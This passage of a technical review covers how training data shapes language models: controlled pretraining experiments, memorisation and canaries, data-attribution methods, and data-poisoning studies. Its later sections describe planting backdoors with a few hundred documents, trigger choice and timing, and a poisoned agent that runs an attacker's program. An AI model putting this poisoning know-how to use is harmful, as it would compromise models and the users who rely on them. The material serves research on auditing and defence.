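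The maths problems taught the model a skill. It correctly answered 99.6 percent of new one-step problems, compared with 39.2 percent for the control, and 51.5 percent of new five-step problems, compared with 5.8 percent. None of the test solutions appeared in the training data, so the model can't have memorised them. The training problems needed at most ten steps, and the skill extended only slightly further. On 11-step problems, the model scored 7.2 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the control and 4.3 percent for guessing.

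The backdoors repeated an earlier experiment by other researchers, who had trained a separate model for each. One trigger, an unusual punctuation mark repeated ten times, made the model repeat the user's prompt. The other, a different symbol repeated ten times, made it produce gibberish. Examples of the first backdoor made up about 0.1 percent of the training data, and examples of the second about 0.01 percent. Both backdoors worked, and without the triggers the model behaved much like the control. Even the model with 179 million parameters learned the first backdoor, though it was too small to learn the maths.

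In the knowledge experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted how much of the experimental text the model saw as training progressed. They took four texts about fictional subjects, such as a Martian government, and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a control program measured the probability that the model being trained assigned to the correct answers to questions about the texts, and compared it with a target that rose steadily from 0 to 0.08. If the probability was more than 5 percent below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training, and if it was more than 5 percent above, the program halved the number. Later in training, the team limited the size of these changes because the doubling had caused spikes.

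The probability ended at 0.05, short of the target, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. The program had inserted 26 million tokens in total, about 0.003 percent of the training data per text. The subjects were fictional and the control gave the answers a very low probability, so the inserted texts must have supplied the knowledge. The program set the dose according to the model's earlier scores, so 0.003 percent may be more or less than the model needed.

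Benchmark contamination can make memorised answers look like a skill. The model's accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on questions that had appeared four times with their answers than on held-back questions, and 19 points higher on questions that had appeared 144 times. The team inserted another set of questions only early in training, and by the end the model had forgotten much of what it had gained from them. The effect of these early questions was still detectable at 144 repetitions and, oddly, at four, but not at the numbers in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with. If so, the same problem could account for some of the 1-point gain.

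The verbatim experiment removed text instead of adding it. The team found 1,000 passages that AI2's model could complete word for word, and replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one. The new model still completed 74.4 percent of them. Many were software licences and other boilerplate, which the model could probably learn from near-copies. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports a similar limit for facts. Adding relevant documents consistently helped models learn a fact and removing them hindered it, but models sometimes failed to learn a fact despite the additions or learned it despite the removals.

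Bordt and Pawelczyk watermarked some of the training text by adding random noise to the vectors that represent it, and later tested whether the model's gradient on that text lined up with the noise. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test detected watermarks more often than chance throughout training, and it detected recent ones best. This recency effect agrees with the experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which models trained at a constant learning rate memorised late canaries best. The learning rate in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run was similar, staying almost constant for the first 90 percent of training. With a single exposure, the watermark was easier to detect than a rare-token canary.

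### Testing whether the experiments interfere

These results are valid only if none of the experiments changed another's outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this condition precisely. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the training run includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others:

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

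For example, the backdoor experiment must produce the same range of results alone as alongside any combination of the other nine. If the condition holds, Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none) measures the effect of experiment i, and one run with all ten experiments can replace ten separate runs. Checking the condition directly would require pretraining a model several times on each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

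Their second check, continual pretraining dependence testing (CPDT), uses less compute. The researchers take a model partway through pretraining and train it for 100 more steps, replacing about 1 percent of the usual data with data from one experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this from the same starting point for each experiment, and then once more with all of them together. The results form a grid in which the diagonal entries are the intended effects and the other entries show interference.

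To confirm that the test could detect interference, they tried it on ten standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on its harder companion, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference in the experiments themselves. The result was the same with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

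The grid covers nine of the ten experiments. It omits the verbatim experiment, which depends on the absence of certain passages throughout training, because 100 steps without them can't undo what the model has already learned. The grid has 72 off-diagonal entries, and a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would normally flag three or four by chance. This test flagged none, so it is probably conservative and could miss small interactions.

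These experiments are plausibly independent because their outcomes are narrow and have little in common. Learning about a fictional Martian government has no obvious bearing on whether a model repeats a prompt after a string of odd characters. Dispositions overlap much more. If a developer plants one set of documents to make a model flattering and another to make it hostile, both sets affect the same replies. A hostile model will probably flatter less, so the amount of flattery in the finished model doesn't measure the effect of the flattery documents alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours.

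CPDT also records only one number per experiment, which for the maths experiment is accuracy on one-step problems. If the maths data also made the model's replies colder, the grid would not show it. 100 steps could also be too few to detect a trait that develops slowly. A developer could still use the test to find pairs of traits that clearly interfere, but finding no interference would not establish that the traits are independent.

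Interference only weakens the bound from a one-run privacy audit, but it can make an estimate of a behavioural effect too high or too low.

### Repetition, dilution and timing

*Hubble* has a simpler design, with eight models that cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens), and data with or without the planted texts. The developers randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so texts with different repetition counts can be compared within the same model.

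Membership inference shows how much the dose matters. These are the AUROC values for passages from little-known books, using the model's prediction error as the score, after training on 500 billion tokens:

| Times planted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single appearance was almost undetectable. The larger model reached 0.73 after 16 appearances, while the smaller one needed 64.

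The same planted texts made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus but only 0.016 percent of the larger one, where memorisation was weaker on nearly every task. *Hubble* calls this dilution. Copies of a text were also further apart in training on the larger corpus, and the design doesn't separate the effect of this spacing from that of the lower share. Dilution may not protect against backdoors in the same way, since other researchers have planted backdoors with about 250 documents in models of very different sizes.

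To study how the timing of the texts affects memorisation, the developers trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, planting the texts in only one half or quarter of each model's training. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. In checkpoints saved during training, memorisation rose while the texts were appearing and fell once they stopped.

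Schwarzschild and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because their learning rate decayed to zero. In *Hubble* the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, so late texts could still change the weights considerably.

### When the held-back texts change too

Random assignment doesn't prevent planted texts from affecting their own controls. *Hubble* checked for interference by training three models with only one type of planted material each: copyrighted-style passages, personal information or test questions. Each matched the main model on its own type, but test questions could still interfere with one another. ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with omitted words, has many questions that share a first sentence. The random draw split these related questions between the planted and held-back groups. A model without planted texts scored almost zero, but models trained on the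 planted questions got more than half of the held-back ones right. *Hubble* concluded that ELLie was unsuitable for studying dilution.

Interference can also lower scores on related questions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to, using pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models trained on one sentence from a pair did worse on the other than on questions unrelated to any of the planted data.

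Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured interference between ordinary documents. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of AI2's pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, with the same data in the same order except for some substitutions. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which document in each pair to insert. AI2's own run served as the control. A document's gain is its average log-likelihood per token in the new model minus that in AI2's model, and the effect of training on it is:

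average gain of inserted documents − average gain of their held-back partners

For new documents inserted once, this effect was 0.0221 nats per token, so the model assigned each token a probability about 2 percent higher. A nat is a unit of log-probability based on the natural logarithm. For research papers alone, the effect was 0.0232. But research papers held back from insertion still gained 0.0421, probably because the model had trained on thousands of similar papers. Without the held-back papers, a researcher comparing the two models would have attributed this larger gain to insertion too.

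A small average effect is also hard to detect in any one document. Even with AI2's run for comparison, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8 percent of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1 percent, using a single threshold for all sources. However, a test that averaged over 13 matched pairs had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted group. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of insertions, up to the maximum of 32.

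When a document appeared in this stage made little difference to its effect on the finished model, although the model forgot a great deal during training. Documents from roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect. The effects of late documents had less time to fade, but those documents also changed the weights less because the learning rate fell to zero over the stage. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant preserved 89 percent of the average effect that remained at the end of the stage.

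### One passage in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage directly. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, each for 9,536 steps. At step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the training batch. There were four versions of the experiment:

- a row with a 194-token passage about an invented pianist for the Beatles
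- the same row with a passage of equal length about Jimmie Nicol, who really did stand in as the band's drummer
- the same row with random characters in place of the passage
- no replacement

They ran each version with eight random seeds. The seed fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so the four runs that shared a seed were bit-for-bit identical until the replacement.

To isolate the effect of a passage, they compared runs that had seen it with same-seed runs that had seen the other prose passage. These are the average reductions in prediction error on the passage, in nats:

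| Passage | 50 steps later | End of training | Smallest effect reliably detectable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the effect appeared with all eight seeds for both passages. By the end, neither result was distinguishable from zero. The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the pianist, because an effect of 0.039 would probably still have been detectable. The drummer's original effect was too small for the experiment to detect reliably at the end, so some or all of it may have persisted.

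The choice of control mattered here too. The replacement changed a whole row of 1,024 tokens, so a run with a passage differed from its untouched twin by more than the passage. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard found a difference of 0.052 nats between one group of runs and their twins on a passage that neither had trained on. If they had compared the runs only with their twins, they could have mistaken general drift for memory of a passage.

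The weights drifted far apart. By the end, the distance between the weights of a run with a replaced row and those of its twin was 44 percent of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the prose did. To see whether the models had also become functionally different, Speck and Shepard blended the weights of each pair in varying proportions and measured how much the prediction error rose. The rise for a run and its twin was only 3 percent of the rise for two runs with different seeds. A developer who measured a row's influence by the distance between weights would therefore greatly overstate its effect, and couldn't tell from that distance what the row contained.

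Drift also limits what researchers can learn from a single pair of runs, such as Bordt and Pawelczyk's model and its control. One pair is convincing evidence for the backdoors, because a model without one would almost never respond to odd punctuation by repeating the prompt. It is much weaker evidence for a small change in a common behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw maths scores vary by about one point between checkpoints even without any intervention.

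## Influence on opinions measured as a hypothesis test

Small changes in common behaviour, such as expressing opinions, are hard to trace to training data. Chatbots sometimes criticise politicians anyway, so a developer who thinks certain training examples made a model more critical has to show that the change is larger than the usual variation between runs. *f-INE* treats this as a hypothesis test, using the mathematics of privacy auditing. Its developers planted instructions with negative answers about Joe Biden and abortion in a language model's fine-tuning data, then checked whether their method could identify them.

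### Scores that change with the order of the data

A data attribution method, as *TRAK* (2023) defines it, gives every training example a score for its importance to a chosen output. Most methods avoid retraining by comparing gradients. If the gradients of a training example and a test question point the same way, a training step on the example also reduces the model's error on the question. Four methods matter here:

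- **Influence functions** multiply the two gradients after adjusting for the curvature of the loss. The score is ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train), where L is the model's error and H is the matrix of its second derivatives.
- **TracIn**, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), follows the error on the test question through training. Its practical version multiplies the two gradients at several saved checkpoints, weights each product by the learning rate, and adds them up.
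- **TRAK** approximates the network with a model that is linear in its weights, and averages the estimates over several trained models, as *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) summarises it.
- **LESS** adapts TracIn to the fine-tuning of large language models. It compares only the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths.

To test how stable such scores are, the developers of *f-INE* trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images. They scored one of those images under both orders. They also repeated training with different random seeds and compared which examples each run selected as influential:

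| Method | Score when the image came earlier | Score when it came later | Consistency across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 8.65 | 3.42 | 0.57 |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 0.56 |
| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 0.74 |
| f-INE | 2.76 | 2.44 | 0.94 |

Consistency is the number of examples that two runs both select, divided by the number that at least one of them selects. If both runs select the same number of examples, a consistency of 0.57 means that about 72 percent of the examples selected by one run are also selected by the other.

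Part of the problem is that the quantity these methods try to estimate is itself unstable. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained digit classifiers on the same 1,000 images in different orders. The scores from influence functions had an average correlation of only 0.07 between two orders. Removing each image and retraining, which most researchers treat as the gold standard, gave a correlation of only 0.11. The difference between a single run with an image and a single run without it is therefore mostly due to chance.

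The checkpoint version of TracIn did much better, with a correlation of 0.85. The original version credits each example with the change in error when the model trains on it, so two identical copies of an example almost always get different scores. The checkpoint version gives both copies the same score, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from the starting weights and the batches often hides the influence of a single training example. They recommend trusting an attribution score only when the influence is consistent across training runs, which they found to be rare.

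Researchers usually reduce noise in attribution scores by averaging. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes noise from retraining from noise in the attribution method itself, and describes averaging several independent runs of the method as common practice for reducing the method's noise. When K and Søgaard averaged scores over many states of the model, TracIn found deliberately poisoned images well on both of their datasets. *f-INE* takes a different approach, because an average can hide differences that matter to a developer.

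### A curve instead of an average

Suppose that removing example A always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing example B raises it by 1 point in a tenth of training runs and otherwise does nothing. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. A developer who plans to retrain once should remove A, but one who plans to train 20 models and keep the best should remove B, because there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will gain the full point.

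*f-INE* therefore compares whole distributions. Let D be the training data and S the subset under suspicion. The developer trains many models, leaving S out of a random half of the runs, and measures something about each model. For each model, the test is between two hypotheses:

- H₀: the model trained on D, including S.
- H₁: the model trained on D without S.

The type I error rate, α, is the share of models trained with S that the test wrongly classifies as trained without it. The type II error rate, β, is the share of models trained without S that the test wrongly classifies as trained with it. A stricter threshold lowers α and raises β. The f-influence of S is the trade-off curve that gives the lowest possible β for every α. If S has no influence on the measurement, no test beats guessing, and the curve is the line β = 1 − α. The further the curve falls below that line, the greater the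 influence.

The curves for A and B cross. Suppose accuracy also varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. At an α of 0.1 percent, the best test detects B's removal in 9.8 percent of runs and A's in 0.5 percent. At an α of 20 percent, it detects B's removal in 28 percent and A's in 37 percent. Neither example is more influential at every error rate, so no single number can rank them fairly.

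A single number is enough when the measurements form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between them, in standard deviations, is the Gaussian influence:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

This is the formula that Nasr and colleagues used to audit DP-SGD. Suppose a developer measures how favourably each model describes Biden, and concludes that the biased instructions were absent whenever the score passes a threshold. Of the models trained with the instructions, 10 percent pass, so α = 0.10. Of the models trained without them, 30 percent fail, so β = 0.30. Then:

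μ = Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.30) = 1.28 + 0.52 ≈ 1.81

Removing the instructions moves the typical model 1.81 standard deviations towards a favourable description. If the instructions had flattered Biden, removing them would have moved the model the other way, and μ would have been negative.

Privacy loss has no such sign, and it also differs from f-influence in scope. Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, including the version behind f-DP auditing, which uses the same curves as f-influence. An f-influence describes only the effect of one subset of one dataset on one measurement. If training satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with a μ of 1, no single record can have a Gaussian influence above 1 or below −1 on any measurement. But a low influence on questions about Biden gives no guarantee about other records or other questions. The subset can also contain 50 instructions, in which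 case μ describes their combined effect and is not divided by 50.

### From one step to a whole run

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs for each subset. *f-INE* avoids this with two theorems adapted from Gaussian differential privacy.

The first is composition. Training consists of many small updates, and if S has Gaussian influences of μ₁, μ₂, …, μₖ on k successive updates, its influence on the whole run is at most:

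√(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²)

An influence of 0.1 on each of 400 steps therefore adds up to at most 0.1 × √400 = 2. This is an upper bound because the formula gives the influence visible to someone who watches every step, and the finished model may retain less. For example, influences of 0.1 on one step and −0.1 on the next combine to 0.14, even though the two effects may cancel. Later training can also overwrite an early effect, as happened to Speck and Shepard's passage about the invented pianist.

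The second theorem is asymptotic normality. An observer who watches every step can add up the evidence from each, and a sum of many small contributions tends towards a bell curve. As the number of steps grows, the trade-off curve approaches the curve for two Gaussians, whatever its shape for a single step. In that limit the curves for different subsets no longer cross, so μ ranks every subset.

The theorem needs many steps that each contribute a little. In the language-model experiment, training passed over each instruction only 15 times, so the limit may not describe that run well.

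### Two lists of gradients

The algorithm has two stages. In the first, it trains a model on all the data, including S, and pauses at regular checkpoints to draw two random batches that don't contain S and add S to one of them. For each batch, it multiplies each example's gradient by the test question's gradient and averages the products. This average approximates how much a training step on the batch would reduce the model's error on the question. 100 checkpoints produce 100 values for batches with S and 100 for batches without it.

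Error falls as training goes on, so values from neighbouring checkpoints share a trend. To remove this trend, the algorithm trains an auxiliary model and subtracts its values from both lists. *f-INE* describes the method as needing a single training run, but its pseudocode trains the auxiliary model alongside the main one.

The second stage moves a threshold from the lowest value to the highest. At each position it counts the two kinds of error and calculates μ. The final score is the μ with the largest magnitude. Like TracIn, the method needs compute in proportion to the number of examples, weights and passes over the data, so it is practical for large models.

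### Fifty biased instructions

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 carefully chosen instructions with answers. The developers added 50 biased instructions about Biden and 50 about abortion. One is a request for two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, and the answer lists two, followed by a claim that critics suspect they are mostly for show.

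The fine-tuned model answered ten questions per topic, each offering a negative and a positive statement. It gave more negative answers than a model fine-tuned on clean LIMA, by 40 percentage points for Biden and 60 for abortion, or four and six answers. If only four answers changed, the probability that all of them became negative by chance would be 1 in 16, and for six it would be 1 in 64. The sample question asks how people generally view Biden's economic policy, so it tests the model's account of public opinion rather than a view the model states as its own.

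The developers then ranked all the training examples by their influence on the answers. Averaged over three training runs, the top 20 percent of the *f-INE* ranking contained more than 60 percent of the biased Biden instructions, compared with 44 percent for LESS and an expected 20 percent for a random ranking. *f-INE* also found more of the abortion instructions than LESS did.

This ranking would help a developer decide what to read first, but it wouldn't be safe to delete everything near the top. The top 20 percent of the roughly 1,100 examples is about 220. About 30 of those would be biased Biden instructions, most of the others would be harmless, and up to 20 biased ones would remain in the data after the deletion. The recall figures also don't show whether a model retrained without the top 220 would return to its original answers.

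*f-INE* scores were also steadier than LESS scores. For each example, the developers divided the standard deviation of its scores across the three runs by the size of their mean. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64 percent lower for *f-INE*. However, the ratio becomes very large when an example's mean score is close to zero, even if its scores hardly vary. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how far the scores are from zero.

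Three runs and ten questions are a small sample. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), even 2,000 prompts were too few for a stable result: the gap in influence scores between differently labelled examples ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers drew. More questions would help *f-INE* only up to a point. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that all questions put to one model share the noise of its training run, which only more runs can average out.

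*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) illustrates how much runs can differ. It tried to trace a behaviour to the practice replies from which the model learned it during reinforcement learning. Three runs with identical settings all produced the behaviour, but with strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 over 20 test prompts. One attribution score had an AUROC of 0.624 on replies sampled from one of these models, but 0.526, no better than chance, on a fresh sample from the same model.

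A stable score isn't necessarily correct. In another test, on a set of handwritten digits with 20 percent deliberately mislabelled, *f-INE* found about as many of the mistakes as TracIn, although its selections had been far more consistent across seeds in the earlier comparison. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) makes a similar point about models for tabular data, where influence functions and TracIn can each give reproducible rankings but disagree about which training tasks mattered.

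### Why the score is not a certified bound

*f-INE* borrows its formula for μ from privacy auditing, but its score isn't a certified lower bound, for several reasons.

The most basic limitation is that no model in the procedure trains without S. The definition of f-influence requires random deletion and retraining, but the algorithm takes a model that has already learned from S and estimates how a batch without S would change it next. In the one-run audit of Steinke and colleagues, by contrast, some canaries are absent from the training data. Drawing conclusions about retraining from *f-INE*'s values relies on the composition theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the influence.

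The values also come from successive checkpoints of the same run. Subtracting the auxiliary model's values reduces their dependence on one another but doesn't remove it, so 100 checkpoints may provide much less evidence than 100 separately trained models. Nasr and colleagues also collected many observations from each run, but DP-SGD adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do.

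Taking the largest μ over all thresholds inflates the score. Suppose S has no influence and both lists of 100 values come from the same distribution. By luck, five of the six highest values might belong to the list without S. A threshold just below them gives α = 0.01 and β = 0.95, and so:

μ = 2.33 − 1.64 = 0.68

If the values were independent, at least five of the top six would come from the same list about a fifth of the time, and a similarly uneven split would be about as likely among the lowest values. At more extreme thresholds, one of the error counts can be zero. The formula then gives an infinite value, and the published pseudocode has no rule for this case.

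Nasr and colleagues also picked their thresholds this way, as did Annamalai and De Cristofaro. They argue that the noise in DP-SGD is Gaussian, so with enough observations every threshold gives about the same μ and choosing among them gains little. This argument doesn't apply to *f-INE*, because its main advantage over LESS depends on different thresholds giving different values of μ.

This is clearest in one of the developers' examples, a biased instruction that asks for a story about Biden's childhood. LESS gave it a score of 0.04 and missed it, while *f-INE* gave it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10 percent. The average values with and without the instruction were close, but the values without it had a long tail to the right. Two bell curves of equal width with nearly the same average would have a μ near zero at every threshold. The score of 2.64 therefore comes from a difference in shape,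 but the argument for using μ depends on the two distributions differing only in position.

The tail may reflect a real effect of the instruction at a few checkpoints, but the pseudocode suggests another possible cause. It calculates the auxiliary model's values on the same batch as the values with S and subtracts them from both lists. Random variation between batches partly cancels in the list with S but not in the list without it. The list without S would then have longer tails, as it does in this example, even if S had no influence. The developers could check this by comparing two lists that both leave S out.

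The ranking is still useful. The algorithm treats every example the same way, so a bias that affects all scores about equally leaves their order mostly intact. The developers planted the biased instructions themselves, so they could check the ranking, and its top 20 percent contained about three times as many planted instructions as a random ranking would. This is good evidence that more influential examples get higher scores, at least for this kind of poison, but it doesn't show that a score of 2.64 can be read as 2.64 standard deviations.

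Actual retraining can supply that meaning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who also define influence as a change in the distribution of trained models, checked their predictions this way on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They estimated how the network's outputs would be distributed if they removed part of the training data, then removed it and retrained. The retrained models' outputs were closer to the predictions than to the original models' outputs.

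A developer could fix the threshold in advance, then fine-tune 100 models with all 50 Biden instructions and 100 without them. If the error rates were again 0.10 and 0.30, their upper confidence limits would be 0.176 and 0.400, and the lower bound on μ at 95 percent confidence would be 1.18 instead of 1.81. That bound would establish at least how far the 50 instructions together had shifted the model's answers. It wouldn't identify them among the other thousand, but the *f-INE* ranking does that fairly well.

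## Backdoors from a fixed number of pretraining documents

A backdoor is easier to measure than an opinion, because ordinary models almost never show the planted behaviour by chance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used backdoors to measure how much planted data it takes to change a model. They pretrained 72 language models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with different numbers of poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size.

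### Three doses and 72 models

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. It trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team trained every combination of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds.

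The researchers measured the backdoor by having each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so gibberish scores very high. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the models did not learn the backdoor.

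The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If the share had mattered instead of the number, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

This part of the experiment had no models trained with zero poisoned documents, but the models trained with 100 largely serve as a control. The backdoor failed in those models, so the phrase does not simply confuse any model that reads it. The doses tested place the threshold only somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could still vary between models within that range.

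### How little clean data dilutes the dose

Larger models learn from fewer examples, and in this experiment they also had more clean data to dilute the poison, so the two effects might have cancelled out. Fine-tuning allowed a cleaner test. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increased the clean data a hundredfold while the model stayed the same. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

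success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a 50 percent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well, but the number needed clearly depends only weakly on n, the total number of examples.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size. In a separate test with 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

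The timing of the poisoned examples also mattered. When they all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero. When they came last and the learning rate decayed towards zero, the backdoor failed to form. Late canaries similarly left little trace in Schwarzschild and colleagues' runs with a decaying learning rate. The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour with the poison spread evenly through training, so it may not hold under other conditions.

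### A harder behaviour takes more documents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an AI agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so the backdoor had to survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an agent.

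With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the program on just 1.4 percent of prompts that contained a rare trigger string. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, and the result comes from a single training run. With about 500,000 documents, the average over three runs was 10.5 percent.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the trigger, reaching 92.7 percent at the higher dose when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion, although all the models trained on the same amount of data.

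### Why a backdoor makes a good canary

An auditor who plants a backdoor can draw the trigger at random from a long list of phrases. The unused phrases then serve as controls, like the unplanted numbers in an exposure test. These controls must not resemble the trigger too closely. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar phrases also activated the backdoor to some extent, until further training on clean data made it more specific to the trigger.

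As another control, the auditor can compare the same model's replies with and without the trigger. Both sets of replies come from identical weights, so the differences between training runs that make opinions hard to trace don't affect the comparison. This comparison alone shows that the phrase affects the model, but not that the documents are the reason. To show that, the auditor also needs to test the unused phrases or some models trained without the documents.

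The behaviour is also very rare without both the poison and the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' tests, models without the poison never issued the planted command, with or without the trigger, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts when the trigger was missing. This rarity is why a single pair of models was enough for Bordt and Pawelczyk's backdoors.

A backdoor can serve this purpose without being dangerous. During pretraining, the developers of Gaperon-8B, an open language model, planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used this model to trace how the trigger's signal passes through the network.

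### Why the bound per document is so small

Suppose an auditor trains 500 models with the 250 documents and 500 without them. Every model in the first group has the backdoor and no model in the second does. The most that 500 models per group can certify is 4.54, at 99 percent confidence, and group privacy spreads this over all the documents:

ε ≥ 4.54 / 250 ≈ 0.018 per document

The separation is perfect, but the audit result is still consistent with a vendor's promise of an ε of 0.02. Certifying an ε of 1 per document would require more than 10^109 models trained without the documents.

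With three models per group, the number of seeds in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a count of successes would certify nothing. At 95 percent confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29 percent, and zero out of three with a rate as high as 71 percent. This does not show that the documents had no effect, because the count ignores the size of the jump in perplexity and the comparison within each model.

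A promise about single documents is just as uninformative about the group. If training guarantees an ε of 1 per document, 250 documents can multiply the probability of a backdoor by up to:

e^(250 × 1) ≈ 4 × 10^108

The guarantee would still hold even if a backdoor were almost impossible without the documents and certain with them. Limiting the increase in the backdoor's probability to a factor of 10 would require an ε of about 0.009 per document, but many practitioners accept values near 8.

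### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy can still provide a certified defence against a few poisoned records. Suppose a developer privately trains many models and takes a majority vote between two possible answers. If 1 percent of models trained on clean data give the wrong answer to a question, k poisoned records can raise that share to at most e^(kε) percent, with δ at 0. The vote is safe as long as the share stays below 50 percent:

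kε < ln 50 ≈ 3.9

An ε of 1 therefore protects this answer against three poisoned records. Protecting it against 250 would take an ε below 0.016.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains tighter certificates. It uses the whole curve of ε and δ values that a training method satisfies, and calculates the effect of k records on DP-SGD directly instead of multiplying ε by k. It also adds noise to the test input so the certificate covers small changes to that input. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the method needs many trained models to estimate the vote.

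Other certificates limit each record's influence without private training. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a small language model on each. The models voted on which software tool to use. A poisoned example can change only one model's vote, so a lead of 2k + 1 votes protects an answer against k poisoned examples. In the typical test case, the certificate showed that an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples to change the answer, close to the maximum possible with 500 models.

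Certifying an answer against 250 pretraining documents in this way would take at least 501 models, each pretrained separately on a small fraction of the corpus, and all of them would have to give that answer. Each certificate also covers only one prompt, so certifying a safe answer to a normal prompt guarantees nothing about the same prompt with a trigger in it.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train many models, each on a random subset of the data with added noise, and combine their predictions by vote. In a test with 10,000 models, two kinds of handwritten digit and 2 percent of the training images poisoned, the vote was correct and provably unaffected by the poisoning on more than 45 percent of test images. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can alter each image only slightly.

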